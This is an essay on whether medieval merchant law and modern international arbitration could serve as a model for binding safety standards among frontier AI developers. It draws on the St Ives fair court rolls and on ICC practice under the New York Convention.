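# Lex mercatoria as a model for binding safety standards among AI developers

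## Lex mercatoria, arbitration and the question for AI developers

Lex mercatoria, Latin for "merchant law", refers to rules that, by the usual account, merchants made and applied among themselves across borders, with judges they chose. Much of modern trade still works in a similar way. Companies from different countries agree to take their disputes to private judges instead of either side's courts, and they usually do what those judges decide. Frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar problem. They compete across borders without a world regulator, and several say they would accept stricter safety rules if their rivals did too. The question is whether they could bind one another by the merchants' method.

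### Why no developer wants to go first

In mid-2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that it expected to slow or pause its most advanced work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) noted that this amounts to a market leader offering to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors halt theirs. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for slower improvement of AI models across the industry. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

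*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that any of these companies could in theory slow down tomorrow, then explains why the industry's proposals depend on mutual collaboration anyway. A developer that spends three extra months testing a model releases it three months late. Customers go elsewhere in the meantime, and so may the investors who pay for the computing power behind the next model. The company bears these losses alone, while everyone shares the benefit of a smaller chance of disaster. Even that benefit may come to nothing if a less careful rival releases something just as dangerous.

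Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Felstead uses a definition from the philosopher Amanda Askell and colleagues, in which all the parties would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect.

There is fair evidence that developers see their position this way. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) quotes that remark and adds that OpenAI, under the same pressure, cut the time it spent on safety testing before release. A company has an obvious motive to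 blame its rivals when it weakens its own safety commitments, but the employees had less to gain from citing competitive pressure.

Felstead's other example is weaker than it looks. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic technological risk, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. None did, and Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. But Amodei holds that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. So at least one developer had a reason to continue that did not depend on its rivals.

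Competition can also encourage responsible practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else to do so. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing, citing safety work. These are real steps, and the second may be expensive, but neither gives a rival several months' lead in building models. Joint limits on speed do carry that risk, and Amodei's September plan treats them as something to coordinate across the industry, with government help.

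The difficulty also extends beyond the United States. Amodei concedes that companies in democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects; beyond that, the projects outside the agreement pull ahead. An agreement that left out a serious competitor would therefore be limited in how much it could require of its members.

### What merchants do instead

In one of its two senses, lex mercatoria, or "law merchant", means the customs and courts of medieval traders at the fairs and in the trading towns of Europe. Economists took an interest in it because it seemed to show order without a state. The best-known economic paper on the subject starts from a setting where effective enforcement does not exist, according to a review by Almendares (2025), *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*. Historians dispute how far merchants managed without rulers.

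The modern lex mercatoria is a looser collection of general contract principles, privately drafted model rules and trade usages. Trade usages are practices so regular in a trade that the law presumes the parties contracted on that basis. Arbitrators sometimes apply this material to cross-border contracts without tying the case to any one country's law. The comparison with AI developers does not depend on whether the modern version descends continuously from the medieval one, as some writers claim, because each offers its own lessons.

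In arbitration, private judges called arbitrators settle a dispute between parties who have agreed to obey them. Their binding decision is called an award. In mediation, a go-between only suggests a solution, which either side may refuse.

Suppose a miller in Egypt buys a cargo of wheat from a seller in Romania under a contract that promises at least 12.5 per cent protein. When the cargo arrives, the miller's laboratory finds 11 per cent. Neither side wants a lawsuit in the other's courts, and their contract sends disputes to a trade association whose arbitrators know grain. The arbitrators examine the samples taken at loading, read the certificates, conclude that the wheat fell short and award the miller a price reduction. The seller pays, because other buyers would hesitate to deal with a firm that ignored awards, and because the miller could otherwise take the award to a state court, which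 would normally enforce it under the 1958 New York Convention.

Among AI developers, a safety standard would take the place of the protein clause. A safety standard is a rule on how a model must be tested, secured, held back or stopped to prevent serious harm. One such rule might forbid developers to release any model that scores above a set level on a test of biological-weapons knowledge until they add further safeguards. A signatory that suspected another of skipping the test would bring a claim. Arbitrators with the right technical background would examine the records and could order the company to withdraw the model.

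### The case for trying it

There are good arguments for applying this model to frontier AI developers. They work in several countries, and a contract can bind companies in all of them without a treaty or a common legislature. There are also few such developers. Thomas estimates that an American industry body for frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen members. Members of small groups that meet repeatedly can more easily monitor one another and remember who cheated.

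The people who know the trade would write the rules. Much of what a rule-maker needs to know about training and testing is a company secret or known only to staff whom governments struggle to hire. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call this the technical deficit of legislatures and regulators. In *On Private Governance*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that nobody yet knows how to govern AI, so the first rules will probably be wrong and need frequent changes. Ball considers such frequent change acceptable for a private body but not for a state, which can imprison people. Mueller and Yoo (2026) reach a similar but more cautious conclusion in *Taking Standards Seriously*, favouring voluntary standards, drawn up in an open process with many kinds of participant, as the best "second-best" when ideal governance is out of reach.

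Contracts and arbitration could also help fill a gap that Anthropic has pointed out. It wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. A contract could set out the first two, and arbitrators, whom companies already trust with disputes over very large sums, could adjudicate.

The first objection to this model concerns who makes the rules. Hadfield and Clark identify a democratic deficit as well as a technical one, because AI standards involve choices about values, and relying on industry leaves those choices to people voters cannot remove. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that the company calling for a slower race was the one winning it. Who makes the rules matters less in the grain trade, since merchants who write bad rules about protein mostly harm other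 merchants. A failure of AI safety could harm people who never signed the agreement. It could also be, in Thomas's words, "irreversible and largely uncompensable", in which case a price reduction would not remedy the harm.

Whether the method can work for AI as it did for the wheat trade depends on six conditions. Somebody has to write rules precise enough for an outsider to apply. The developers that matter have to consent, including those that would rather stay out and profit from the others' restraint. Breaches have to leave evidence that an arbitrator can see, even inside secretive companies. Compensation, the usual remedy in commerce, has to be meaningful even when the loss could be catastrophic. Membership has to be valuable enough that developers fear expulsion. State courts have to enforce the awards, or at least not punish competitors for agreeing to hold back. Merchants had some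 way of meeting each condition. For AI developers, some conditions are harder to meet than others, and failing one may undermine the rest. For example, developers won't fear expulsion if nobody can check whether they comply.

### Rules that keep themselves and rules that do not

Some rules hardly need a judge because they solve a coordination problem. Grain traders, for example, all gain from a common method of measuring protein. They may fight over which method to adopt, since each would prefer the one its own laboratory uses. But once they have settled on a method, a firm that uses a different one only confuses its own customers and gains nothing.

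If the price of wheat rises by a fifth between signature and delivery, the Romanian seller could make more money by selling the cargo to someone else. The problem is then one of cooperation, because all sellers gain if they all honour their contracts, but each gains more by breaking its own while the others keep theirs.

Suppose a company is certain that its rivals will follow the rule and that nobody would notice if it did not. The problem is one of coordination if the company would follow the rule anyway, and one of cooperation if it would be tempted to break it.

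AI safety involves both coordination and cooperation problems. Agreeing on a shared format for reporting accidents is mostly coordination, as is agreeing on what "high" biological risk means. A rule that every finished model must wait two months for outside tests requires cooperation, because a developer that releases early while all the others wait has the market for new models to itself. Coordination rules need good drafting and some publicity, while cooperation rules need someone to detect breaches and a penalty larger than the gain from a breach. A group of developers could do very well at coordination and fail completely at cooperation, and an outsider who saw only their published standards might not be able to tell.

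The developers' own statements leave it unclear how hard the cooperation problem is. Read literally, Anthropic's offer implies that it would hold back quite willingly once it was sure the others would too. If that is true of all the developers, they lack only assurance, and inspection would matter much more than penalties. On Askell's definition, however, each developer still believes it would gain by defecting, so inspection without penalties would record breaches but not prevent them.

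On the day of the September endorsements, Berkowitz reports, the former Trump official David Sacks in effect dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that a refusal would expose a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules bent to suit the companies under them. A refusal would be weak evidence of that, because even a developer that sincerely wanted joint restraint would refuse to slow down alone. Two sincere developers might agree to slow down together, but their lawyers could advise against it because of competition law, the subject of Felstead's article. It seems wiser to plan for developers that are not sincere and to include penalties, since these do little harm among companies that would have behaved anyway, while an agreement that relies on goodwill fails as soon as one company lacks it.

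### Earlier comparisons with merchant law

Lawyers have adapted the term "lex mercatoria" to digital technology since the 1990s. In 1998 Joel Reidenberg coined "lex informatica" for the rules that the design of networks and software imposes on users. In *Lex Reformatica*, Katyal (2022) compares internet users to travelling merchants. Both crossed borders and faced conflicting local laws, and common practices could give them basic fairness independent of any one place. But Katyal is critical of the result, and asks who won and who lost during decades of light regulation, under norms that developed outside legal restraint. Facebook, for example, let advertisers hide housing advertisements from particular racial groups. The people who never saw the advertisements had no part in making that rule, and third parties to an agreement between AI developers would likewise have no part in making its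 rules.

The fullest recent comparison is between the medieval law merchant and blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep jointly without a central owner. *The past, present, and future of polycentric legal order* (Murtazashvili, Palida and Madison, 2026) treats both as frameworks for exchange that work, to varying degrees, outside state authority. *Lex Mercatoria'dan Lex Cryptographia'ya* (Öçal, 2026) compares merchant law with "lex cryptographia", the rules that blockchains carry in their code. Merchant courts settled disputes after they arose, whereas a blockchain contract is a program that tries to settle everything in advance, for instance by releasing payment only when both sides have deposited what they owe. Even blockchains have needed human judgment. When an attacker drained a large fund on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016 through a flaw in the fund's code, the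 participants had to decide collectively whether to reverse the theft. A safety standard for AI would be even harder to automate, since no ledger can make a company test a model honestly, so developers would need something closer to the merchants' judges than to the blockchain's code.

Other publications already connect arbitration and AI. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* covers disputes over purchases that AI agents make for people. *Soft Law for Anxious Minds and Imaginary Problems*, a Wolters Kluwer blog article, argues that guidelines for using AI in arbitration came too early, citing lex mercatoria, which grew out of custom and real disputes. This argument poses a problem for AI safety standards. Merchants could learn from repeated losses, but AI developers would have to write their most important rules before the disaster those rules are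 meant to prevent, drawing on near misses and test results.

No published work appears to have applied lex mercatoria at length to safety rules between AI developers. The nearest proposals draw on other models and have government back the private rule-makers from the outset. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Thomas would have Congress make membership of an industry body compulsory, as it is for American stockbrokers. In Reidenberg's account, medieval merchants developed their norms independently of local sovereigns, without government backing. Surviving records of medieval trade, however, show that rulers and town officials were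 much more closely involved with the merchants' courts than his account suggests.

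## How medieval merchants settled disputes, and how far they did it without rulers

Three modern writers did much to spread the belief that medieval merchants governed themselves. The legal historian Harold Berman wrote in 1983 that professional merchants had developed an integrated body of law, from the eleventh century onwards, for trade between cities and overseas. He said this law covered sales, transport, insurance and finance, and that the merchants at each market or fair elected judges from among themselves to apply it. The lawyer Leon Trakman held that courts of this kind recognised merchants' capacity "to regulate their own affairs". The economist Bruce Benson (2010) goes furthest, claiming that by the end of the eleventh century customary law governed virtually all commercial transactions in Europe and the Middle East, and that merchants produced, adjudicated and enforced this law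 privately. In his account, a trader who defied a judgment risked ostracism by other merchants.

Speed was part of the appeal. Trans-Lex, an online collection on transnational commercial law, reproduces a passage about "men with dusty feet" who settled their disputes in the same way from Champagne to St Ives. The passage also describes English courts on the beach that judged sailors' cases "between tide and tide". If medieval trade worked like this, it would be an encouraging precedent for competing AI developers.

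An early source of the idea is *Consuetudo, vel Lex Mercatoria* (1622), a commercial manual by the merchant Gerard Malynes. Malynes described a customary law of merchants that all kingdoms approved, no prince had established, and traders observed "in all places". But he was taking sides in a dispute between courts. Kadens explains in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that England's common-law courts were then competing for cases with the Admiralty and the Chancery, whose procedure Malynes thought better suited to commerce. If merchant law belonged to all nations, the common-law judges had no special claim to it. Sir John Davies, a lawyer writing in support of James I, had said much the same around 1619. Both men wrote about four centuries after the great English fairs peaked.

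Court rolls from the fairs are better evidence. The fullest English series from before the Black Death comes from St Ives in Huntingdonshire and includes fourteen surviving annual rolls from between 1270 and 1324. Sachs (2002) tested the traditional account against these rolls in *The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives*.

### A broker's claim in 1287

St Ives was a village whose Easter fair drew merchants from as far away as Italy. In 1110 Henry I granted the abbey of Ramsey the right to hold the fair and a court for it. The abbot or his representatives appointed the court's presiding steward, bailiffs and clerks, and the fines went to the abbot's treasury.

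The rolls, parts of which Harvard's Ames Foundation publishes in translation, include a claim by a broker called Gilbert Ribaud. In December 1285, in Bury St Edmunds, William Russell and Walter Clerk had agreed to pay Ribaud 12 pence for each of eleven sacks of feathers that he sold for them. He found a buyer from Provins, in France. More than a year later, he claimed 9s. 6d. in unpaid commission in the St Ives court, plus half a mark (6s. 8d.) in damages. Eleven sacks should have earned him 11 shillings, so the two men may already have paid him a little.

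The court took feathers from Russell and Clerk as a pledge. Ribaud then stated his claim aloud and produced people to support it. The defendants denied it "word for word" and offered to prove their denial by wager of law, in which a defendant swore that the claim was false and a fixed number of other people swore with him. If they all completed the oath, he won at once, without anyone examining documents or questioning witnesses to the deal.

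Russell and Clerk first had to find sureties to guarantee that they would come back to swear, but they found none. Ames Foundation's *A Glimpse at the Local Courts* (2018), a set of teaching notes, points out that they failed before they had begun to look for people to take the oath with them. Ribaud asked for judgment against them as if they stood convicted, and he got it. The court ordered them to pay him and made them liable to a fine for withholding the money. Because they were poor, they could offer only their own bodies as security, but the court later released each of them on his own promise. The entry ends there, and nobody knows whether Ribaud received his commission.

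Other cases from St Ives show more clearly who judged. In 1311 two servants wanted to swear, on behalf of their absent master, that a horse seized for someone else's debt belonged to him. The court called together all the merchants at the fair, English and foreign, who decided that servants could do this "in this and similar cases". So merchants acted as judges, and here they seem to have made a new rule. But the villagers of St Ives, most of them unfree, gave judgment alongside them. Sachs found the same arrangement in the abbot's ordinary manor courts, where peasants decided cases about land and debts under their lord's steward, though nobody describes those peasants as self-governing.

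The court could also send a jury to find out what had happened. In 1291 Peter Long of London claimed 600 ells of canvas from Geoffrey of Cam. Long said his broker had bought the canvas at 29 shillings a hundred and sealed the bargain with a "God's penny", a small coin handed over to show that a sale was complete. Geoffrey replied that the broker had offered only 27 shillings and had thrown the coin down against his will. Both men asked for an inquest. The jurors reported that Geoffrey had never agreed to the sale on the terms Long alleged. Long became liable to a fine for his false claim, but Brother John of Eton, the warden of the fair, pardoned him.

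Juries were not always available. In 1293 a defendant produced a letter, almost certainly forged, in which his absent creditor acknowledged full payment of an £11 debt. The creditor's representative asked for a jury to investigate, but the court ruled that nobody could contest another man's deed and fined the representative. Sachs thinks the defendant knew the rule and relied on it.

### What the abbot and the king supplied

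The abbot's men seized goods, collected fines and took people to jail. In 1293 one plaintiff argued that only the abbot and his bailiffs had authority to seize merchants' goods at the fair. Merchants must have hesitated to lend to a known cheat, but Sachs found no sign at St Ives of the organised ostracism Benson describes. Some defendants appear in the rolls repeatedly, so they evidently kept trading.

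Private arbitration, which matters most for the comparison with AI developers, hardly appears in the published court records. Sachs found one clear instance, from 1287, when two plaintiffs and a defendant took their dispute to a man named Bartholomew of Acre. The court accepted the outcome only after the defendant had paid 12 pence to cover the fines of both sides. Parties who wanted to settle among themselves needed the court's permission and had to protect the abbot's right to his money. Merchants may have arbitrated without the court's knowledge, and those cases would leave no trace in its rolls. But nobody in the published rolls asked the court to enforce an arbitrator's award.

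The abbot's interests could also influence his court. Litigants offered him a share of their winnings in return for help, and his officials pardoned people who worked for him. In 1300 the court suspended a judgment against one of the bishop of Ely's men because the bishop and the abbot were about to negotiate over their own disputes.

Bigger cases could go to the king. In 1278 William of Dunstable complained that 103 sacks of wool he had bought in Winchester for about £483 did not match the samples he had seen. The Ames Foundation reckons that sum could have hired 241 carpenters for a year. Edward I ordered two royal justices to hear the complaint in the presence of Winchester merchants. When the seller, Robert le Bal, objected that he had not received proper notice, the merchants testified that three days was enough under the law merchant. Le Bal walked out. The jury upheld most of the complaint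 but put the loss at roughly £40 instead of the £100 Dunstable had claimed. The justices ordered le Bal's arrest, though there is no evidence that Dunstable ever collected. The court relied on the merchants' knowledge of the trade, but its judges and the threat of prison came from the king.

Kings legislated for merchants too. The Statute of Acton Burnell (1283) let merchants register debts with public officials, who could then act against debtors who did not pay. The harsher Statute of Merchants replaced it in 1285 and required immediate imprisonment until the debtor had paid in full. Two years later the merchants at St Ives gathered to hear a royal command that was probably about this law. But Sachs found only one case in the published rolls that relied on it, and in that case the court gave the debtor a chance to sell his goods first, which the new statute did not permit. Judges at the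 fair treated royal statutes with some freedom and ignored at least one. This gives some support to the traditional account, although the freedom belonged to the abbot's court as much as to the merchants.

In the Carta Mercatoria of 1303, Edward I freed foreign merchants from many taxes and tolls and ordered his officials to give them speedy justice "according to the law merchant". For contract disputes, however, the charter referred to the customs of the fair or town where the parties had made the bargain. The king seems to have expected those customs to differ from place to place.

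Edward III made more systematic use of merchants' expertise in the Statute of the Staple (1353), which gave a group of towns joint control of the trade in wool, leather and lead. Each town had a court under a mayor who knew the law merchant, and two foreign merchants sat with him to hear foreigners' complaints. Disputes over badly packed or poor wool went to a panel of two Germans, two Lombards and two Englishmen, and nobody could contradict their sworn finding. The panel was very close to the expert arbitration of the modern grain trade, except that a king had set it up.

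### Making neighbours pay

Until 1275 a creditor at an English fair could pursue a debtor's whole community as well as the debtor, which at first sight looks like merchants policing each other. If a man from Leicester failed to pay, the court could seize the goods of other Leicester traders at the fair. In 1275 William of Fleetbridge and his wife Amice successfully sued the community of Leicester at St Ives, arguing that Leicester's own court had failed to do them justice over a debt.

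The threat gave traders a strong reason to make a dishonest neighbour pay, and gave town courts a reason to treat outsiders fairly. Carrying it out meant taking property from people who had not made the contract and might never have heard of it, and required both officers with the power to seize goods and the king's permission. Edward I ended the practice for English communities in the Statute of Westminster I (1275), and the published St Ives records contain no later case in which the court seized an English community's goods over one person's debt. Foreign communities could be exempt only if they could show a royal charter. In 1315, when the king ordered the seizure of all Flemish merchants' goods at the fair, the court moved at once to comply.

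### Customs that differed from fair to fair

The evidence that merchant law was uniform is even weaker than the evidence that it was private. Sachs examined 332 published St Ives cases and found eleven that the court decided, at least in part, "according to the law merchant". The editors had chosen cases that shed light on commercial law, so the proportion in the full rolls could well be lower. Most of the eleven concerned procedure, and they were not always consistent. Gerard of Cologne needed five people to swear with him before he could recover his casks of wine, but claimants to seized goods in two other cases needed only two.

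Towns differed over what happened to seized goods when a defendant never appeared. At St Ives, the plaintiff received them when the fair closed. At Stamford in 1281, the court held them for a year and a day. Officials at Boston said in 1301 that the plaintiff kept them until the next fair before they were valued. A cloth merchant from Guisnes took the question to the royal court of King's Bench in 1315. He said that every fair in the realm kept such goods for a year, while the abbot's bailiff claimed that the law merchant required immediate valuation and payment. The judges called a jury of forty-eight merchants from four cities to say what the custom was, but the answer has not survived.

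Even the effect of handing over a God's penny varied from place to place. At St Ives it completed a sale, but in twelfth-century Preston a seller could still back out before delivery by repaying double. The Carta Mercatoria barred both sides from withdrawing once the coin had changed hands, yet in Waterford, some years later, a buyer could still "repent" by paying ten shillings.

*Lex Mercatoria*, a London lawyer's treatise from about the 1280s, states that merchant law never allowed a defendant to clear himself by oath, but scores of defendants did so at St Ives, sixty miles away. The treatise also calls the common law the "mother" of mercantile law, which suggests that merchant law was not an independent legal order.

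Kadens also searched merchants' handbooks in six languages and found none that set out a body of customary sales law for long-distance traders. Kadens argued that merchants did not need one, because local governments protected their rights and a well-developed network of services, including brokers, helped them to trade. The buyer from Provins did not have to know the customs of Bury St Edmunds if the broker Ribaud knew them. Rules that did spread widely had usually done so through contracts and legislation, since a merchant can copy a form of contract from one city to the next much more easily than a custom. An earlier article, *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (Kadens 2004), had argued that merchant customs might have failed to regulate commerce at all without public police power behind them.

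The historian Charles Donahue (2004), in *Medieval and Early Modern Lex Mercatoria*, also rejects the idea that merchants made a common European law of sales. The article's subtitle, *An Attempt at the Probatio Diabolica*, uses a lawyers' term for a nearly impossible proof. The term suits the critics' position because they have to show that something did not exist.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders of the traditional account can answer that local variation doesn't refute it. William Mitchell, who wrote a history of the law merchant in 1904, accepted that almost every town had its own version but considered them all "varieties of the same species". They shared a respect for custom, quick procedure and a preference for fairness over technicalities. Sachs replies that these features describe how courts worked and include no rule about what a buyer owes a seller. That seems right, although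 quick and fair procedure mattered a lot to a merchant who had to be in another town the following week.

St Ives was only one fair. In Italian cities, senior merchants elected by their peers judged commercial disputes in consular courts, and the German towns of the Hanseatic League also had merchant courts. These courts come much closer to Berman's description than anything at St Ives. But the merchants' organisations there belonged to a wider civic order and could use coercion, so they are better examples of merchants holding public power than of merchants settling disputes without it.

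*One More Time With Feeling*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, defends the law merchant against three objections: that international trade was too small in earlier times to matter, that private arbitration always relies on the state in the background, and that the lex mercatoria is a myth. It argues that the evidence contradicts all three. Its reply to the third concerns the law merchant's role in present-day disputes, so even if it succeeded, it would not establish that the medieval account is true.

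Perhaps the best evidence for the defenders is that merchants kept using the fair courts. Sachs (2012), in *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair*, finds this puzzling because the courts kept formal procedures and old-fashioned methods of proof, and merchants could in principle have relied on private arrangements. Ribaud's case suggests one explanation, since the court sat where the defendants were trading, heard the claim promptly, and already held their feathers.

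The traditional account is therefore partly right, although merchants and their courts were mostly not independent of public power. Merchants did judge one another, and sometimes settled new questions of law. The courts were usually fast. Most claims at St Ives took a day or two, although a plaintiff whose opponent stayed away could wait a year for his money. Merchants across Europe also shared instruments such as bills of exchange, and courts in many places accepted their account books as proof.

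This removes the historical argument for leaving AI developers to govern themselves. *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2006), the published version of Sachs's thesis, criticises advocates of corporate self-regulation who treat global companies as successors to the travelling merchants and urge them to replace conflicting national laws with their own. *The search for a medieval Lex mercatoria* calls this use of the past "both inconsistent and unhistorical". AI developers might still bind one another without government, but the Middle Ages give little reason to expect it.

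The medieval evidence supports a more modest model, in which people from the trade decide cases and a public authority enforces their decisions. Engineers could judge whether a developer had skipped a required test, much as the staple towns' panels judged badly packed wool. But they would lack the abbot's power over the defendant's goods, so developers would need another means of enforcement, perhaps depositing money in advance or relying on state courts, as modern arbitration does. Developers would also have to consider the interests of whoever backs the tribunal. The abbot's court suspended a judgment to suit his dealings with a bishop, and a government might do the same for a company whose models its army was using.

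## How modern commercial arbitration works and why it depends on state courts

Arbitrators today have less power than the steward of the St Ives fair. They cannot seize a debtor's goods or send him to jail, so if a company has to be forced to do something, a state court must do it. Companies still bring arbitrators very large disputes. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation in Paris, runs the best-known arbitration service, and ICC (2026) counted 881 new cases in 2025, over sums that ranged from less than $2,500 to $31 billion. The service, called the International Court of Arbitration, helps to appoint the arbitrators and checks their draft decisions, but it is not a state court and does not decide cases itself.

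### One dispute, from the clause to the bank account

Suppose a Spanish company builds a power station for a utility in Brazil. The contract promises 400 megawatts, but the finished station produces 360. The utility wants $20 million in compensation, and the builder blames the fuel.

When the two companies signed the contract, they agreed how to handle such a dispute. Their arbitration clause provides for three arbitrators under the ICC's rules, with Paris as the seat, and another clause makes Swiss law govern the contract. The seat determines which country's arbitration law applies and which courts can annul the award, even if the arbitrators hold the hearing elsewhere. In about nine out of ten ICC cases in 2025, the parties chose the seat themselves, most often a French city.

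No judge has taken part so far. But suppose the builder now sues in Madrid. If the utility objects, the Spanish court must send both companies to arbitration unless the arbitration clause is void or unworkable. This duty comes from Article II of the New York Convention (Centre for International Law, *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*). The builder cannot avoid arbitration by arguing that the whole construction contract is invalid. National laws increasingly treat the arbitration clause as a separate agreement and let arbitrators decide whether they have jurisdiction (Stone Sweet, 2006, *The new Lex Mercatoria and transnational governance*).

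The utility files its claim and names one arbitrator. The builder names another, and those two choose the president. If the builder refuses to name anyone, the ICC appoints someone for it, so a company cannot stop a case by ignoring it. Without an institution like the ICC, the utility would have to ask a court to appoint the arbitrator. The builder may also object that an arbitrator is biased, but the ICC accepted only two of the 38 challenges it received in 2025.

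Many disputes end early. In 2025, parties withdrew 346 ICC cases before a final award, more than half before the ICC had appointed a tribunal. If the builder's dispute continues, the arbitrators read engineers' reports, question witnesses and perhaps visit the station. They can order the builder to produce its test records and draw conclusions if it refuses. They have no authority over the fuel supplier, which never agreed to arbitrate, so a court may have to summon the supplier to testify. A court can also freeze the builder's money if the builder starts moving it out of reach.

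Two of the three arbitrators then find against the builder and order it to pay $14 million. A majority is enough for an award. Three-member ICC tribunals split over 45 of their 322 awards in 2025, and in all 34 cases where the dissenter's identity is known, one of the parties had nominated that arbitrator. The ICC reads every draft award before the arbitrators issue it. In 2025 it approved 607 drafts, all but twelve of them with comments, and sent 67 back. It can require changes of form and point out problems of substance, but the arbitrators decide the case.

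The builder can ask a court in Paris to annul the award. The French judges will consider whether the arbitrators had jurisdiction and treated both sides fairly, but they will not retry the dispute about the fuel. If they annul the award, courts in other countries may refuse to enforce it, although the Convention does not oblige them to. In White & Case's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), 61% of respondents thought that an award annulled at the seat should not be enforceable elsewhere.

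Suppose the award survives and the builder still does not pay. The utility finds that the builder has a bank account in Houston, so it takes the award and the arbitration agreement to an American federal court. The judge confirms the award, and American officials can then seize the money as they would for any unpaid judgment. If the challenge in Paris were still pending, the judge could wait for the result and could order the builder to provide security in the meantime.

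### The duty to enforce and the seven grounds for refusal

More than 170 states have joined the Convention. Under Article III, their courts must treat foreign awards as binding and enforce them, without imposing substantially harsher conditions or higher fees than for domestic awards. They may refuse only on the seven grounds listed in Article V. The losing party must prove one of the first five, but a court may raise the last two on its own initiative. In a guide for judges, the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA) calls the closed list and the loser's burden of proof key features of the treaty.

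| Ground for refusal in Article V | How it could arise between AI developers |
|---|---|
| A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid | The law that governs the agreement makes it void |
| The loser had no proper notice or could not present its case | The arbitrators relied on secret test results that the accused developer never saw |
| The award goes beyond what the parties agreed to arbitrate | The agreement covers releases, but the award stops a training run |
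| The tribunal or its procedure did not match the agreement | The agreement required a machine-learning expert on the panel, and there was none |
| The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has annulled or suspended it | The accused developer has won its challenge at the seat |
| The enforcing country does not allow arbitration of the subject | That country reserves decisions about military models to its government |
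| Enforcement would be contrary to the enforcing country's public policy | A court finds that withdrawing the model would endanger national security |

The list of grounds for refusing enforcement does not include errors on the merits. A court that thinks the arbitrators misread the contract or misunderstood an engineer must still enforce their award.

Stone Sweet reports that national courts have read the public policy exception narrowly, even though each country decides what its own public policy is. His example is Sun Oil, an American company that stopped exploring for oil in Libya. The US government had banned travel to Libya on American passports, prohibited trade in oil and technology, and refused Sun an export licence. An ICC tribunal nevertheless ordered Sun to pay a Libyan company $20 million. Sun argued in an American court that enforcing the award would punish it for obeying its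 own government. The court enforced the award in 1990, reasoning that public policy and foreign policy are not the same. According to a 1992 count that Stone Sweet cites, American courts had refused to enforce only two foreign awards since 1970, and those only in part.

That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to enforce an award against a developer in its home country. But the court only had to make Sun pay for its withdrawal, not order it back to Libya against the government's wishes. A judge might well be more hesitant to order a developer to switch off a model that the judge's own government was using.

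### Deciding by rules that no state made

In the power station case, the arbitrators applied Swiss law because the contract required it. The parties could instead have chosen rules that belong to no country. Many arbitration statutes follow the 1985 Model Law of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law. Cuniberti's *Three Theories of Lex Mercatoria* reports that 67 countries had adopted at least part of it by 2013. Article 28 of the Model Law requires arbitrators to apply the "rules of law" that the parties choose. Lawyers read this phrase as broader than "law" and as including rules that do not come from a state.

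If the parties don't choose which rules govern their dispute, arbitrators under the Model Law must determine the applicable law using conflict-of-laws rules, which courts use when more than one country's law could apply to a case. French, Swiss and Dutch statutes and the ICC's own rules let arbitrators apply non-state rules directly. Cuniberti found 53 published or reported awards in which arbitrators had done this although the parties had not asked for it, 47 of them from ICC tribunals. Most awards stay confidential, so nobody knows how common the practice is.

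The most complete set of non-state rules is the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts. About a dozen academics drafted them, and UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute for the unification of private law, adopted them in 1994. They cover the making, interpretation, performance and breach of contracts in as much detail as many national codes. According to Stone Sweet, the institute decided not to submit them to governments because it feared that treaty negotiations would put states' priorities ahead of traders'. But the drafters started from national contract laws rather than simply recording what merchants do, and they sometimes preferred a rare solution to a common one. For instance, they gave a party the right to ask for renegotiation if events made its obligations much more burdensome, a right that many national laws reject. If AI developers adopted the Principles,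 a company falling behind a competitor outside the agreement could invoke this right to reopen a costly safety rule, unless the agreement excluded it.

Article 28 requires arbitrators to take account of trade usages in every case, whichever law governs the contract, and the American Uniform Commercial Code treats a usage of trade as part of the parties' bargain. A trade can therefore rely on its own practices without giving up the protection of a national law. The grain trade does this. Its international association, GAFTA, publishes dozens of model contracts with detailed rules and runs its own arbitration, but the contracts state that English law governs them. The American grain association's arbitrators apply its trade rules first and have turned to the Uniform Commercial Code in the rare cases the rules did not settle.

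### Goldman, Gaillard and the sceptics

In a series of articles that began in 1964, the French scholar Berthold Goldman argued that international trade had produced its own legal order, which could govern contracts in place of national law. He presented it as a revival of the medieval law merchant. Clive Schmitthoff drew the same historical parallel at about the same time but did not claim that the new order was completely independent of states. Goldman's theory influenced legislation, and courts in France, Austria and England have upheld or enforced arbitral awards that rested on non-state principles, but the medieval parallel has held up less well.

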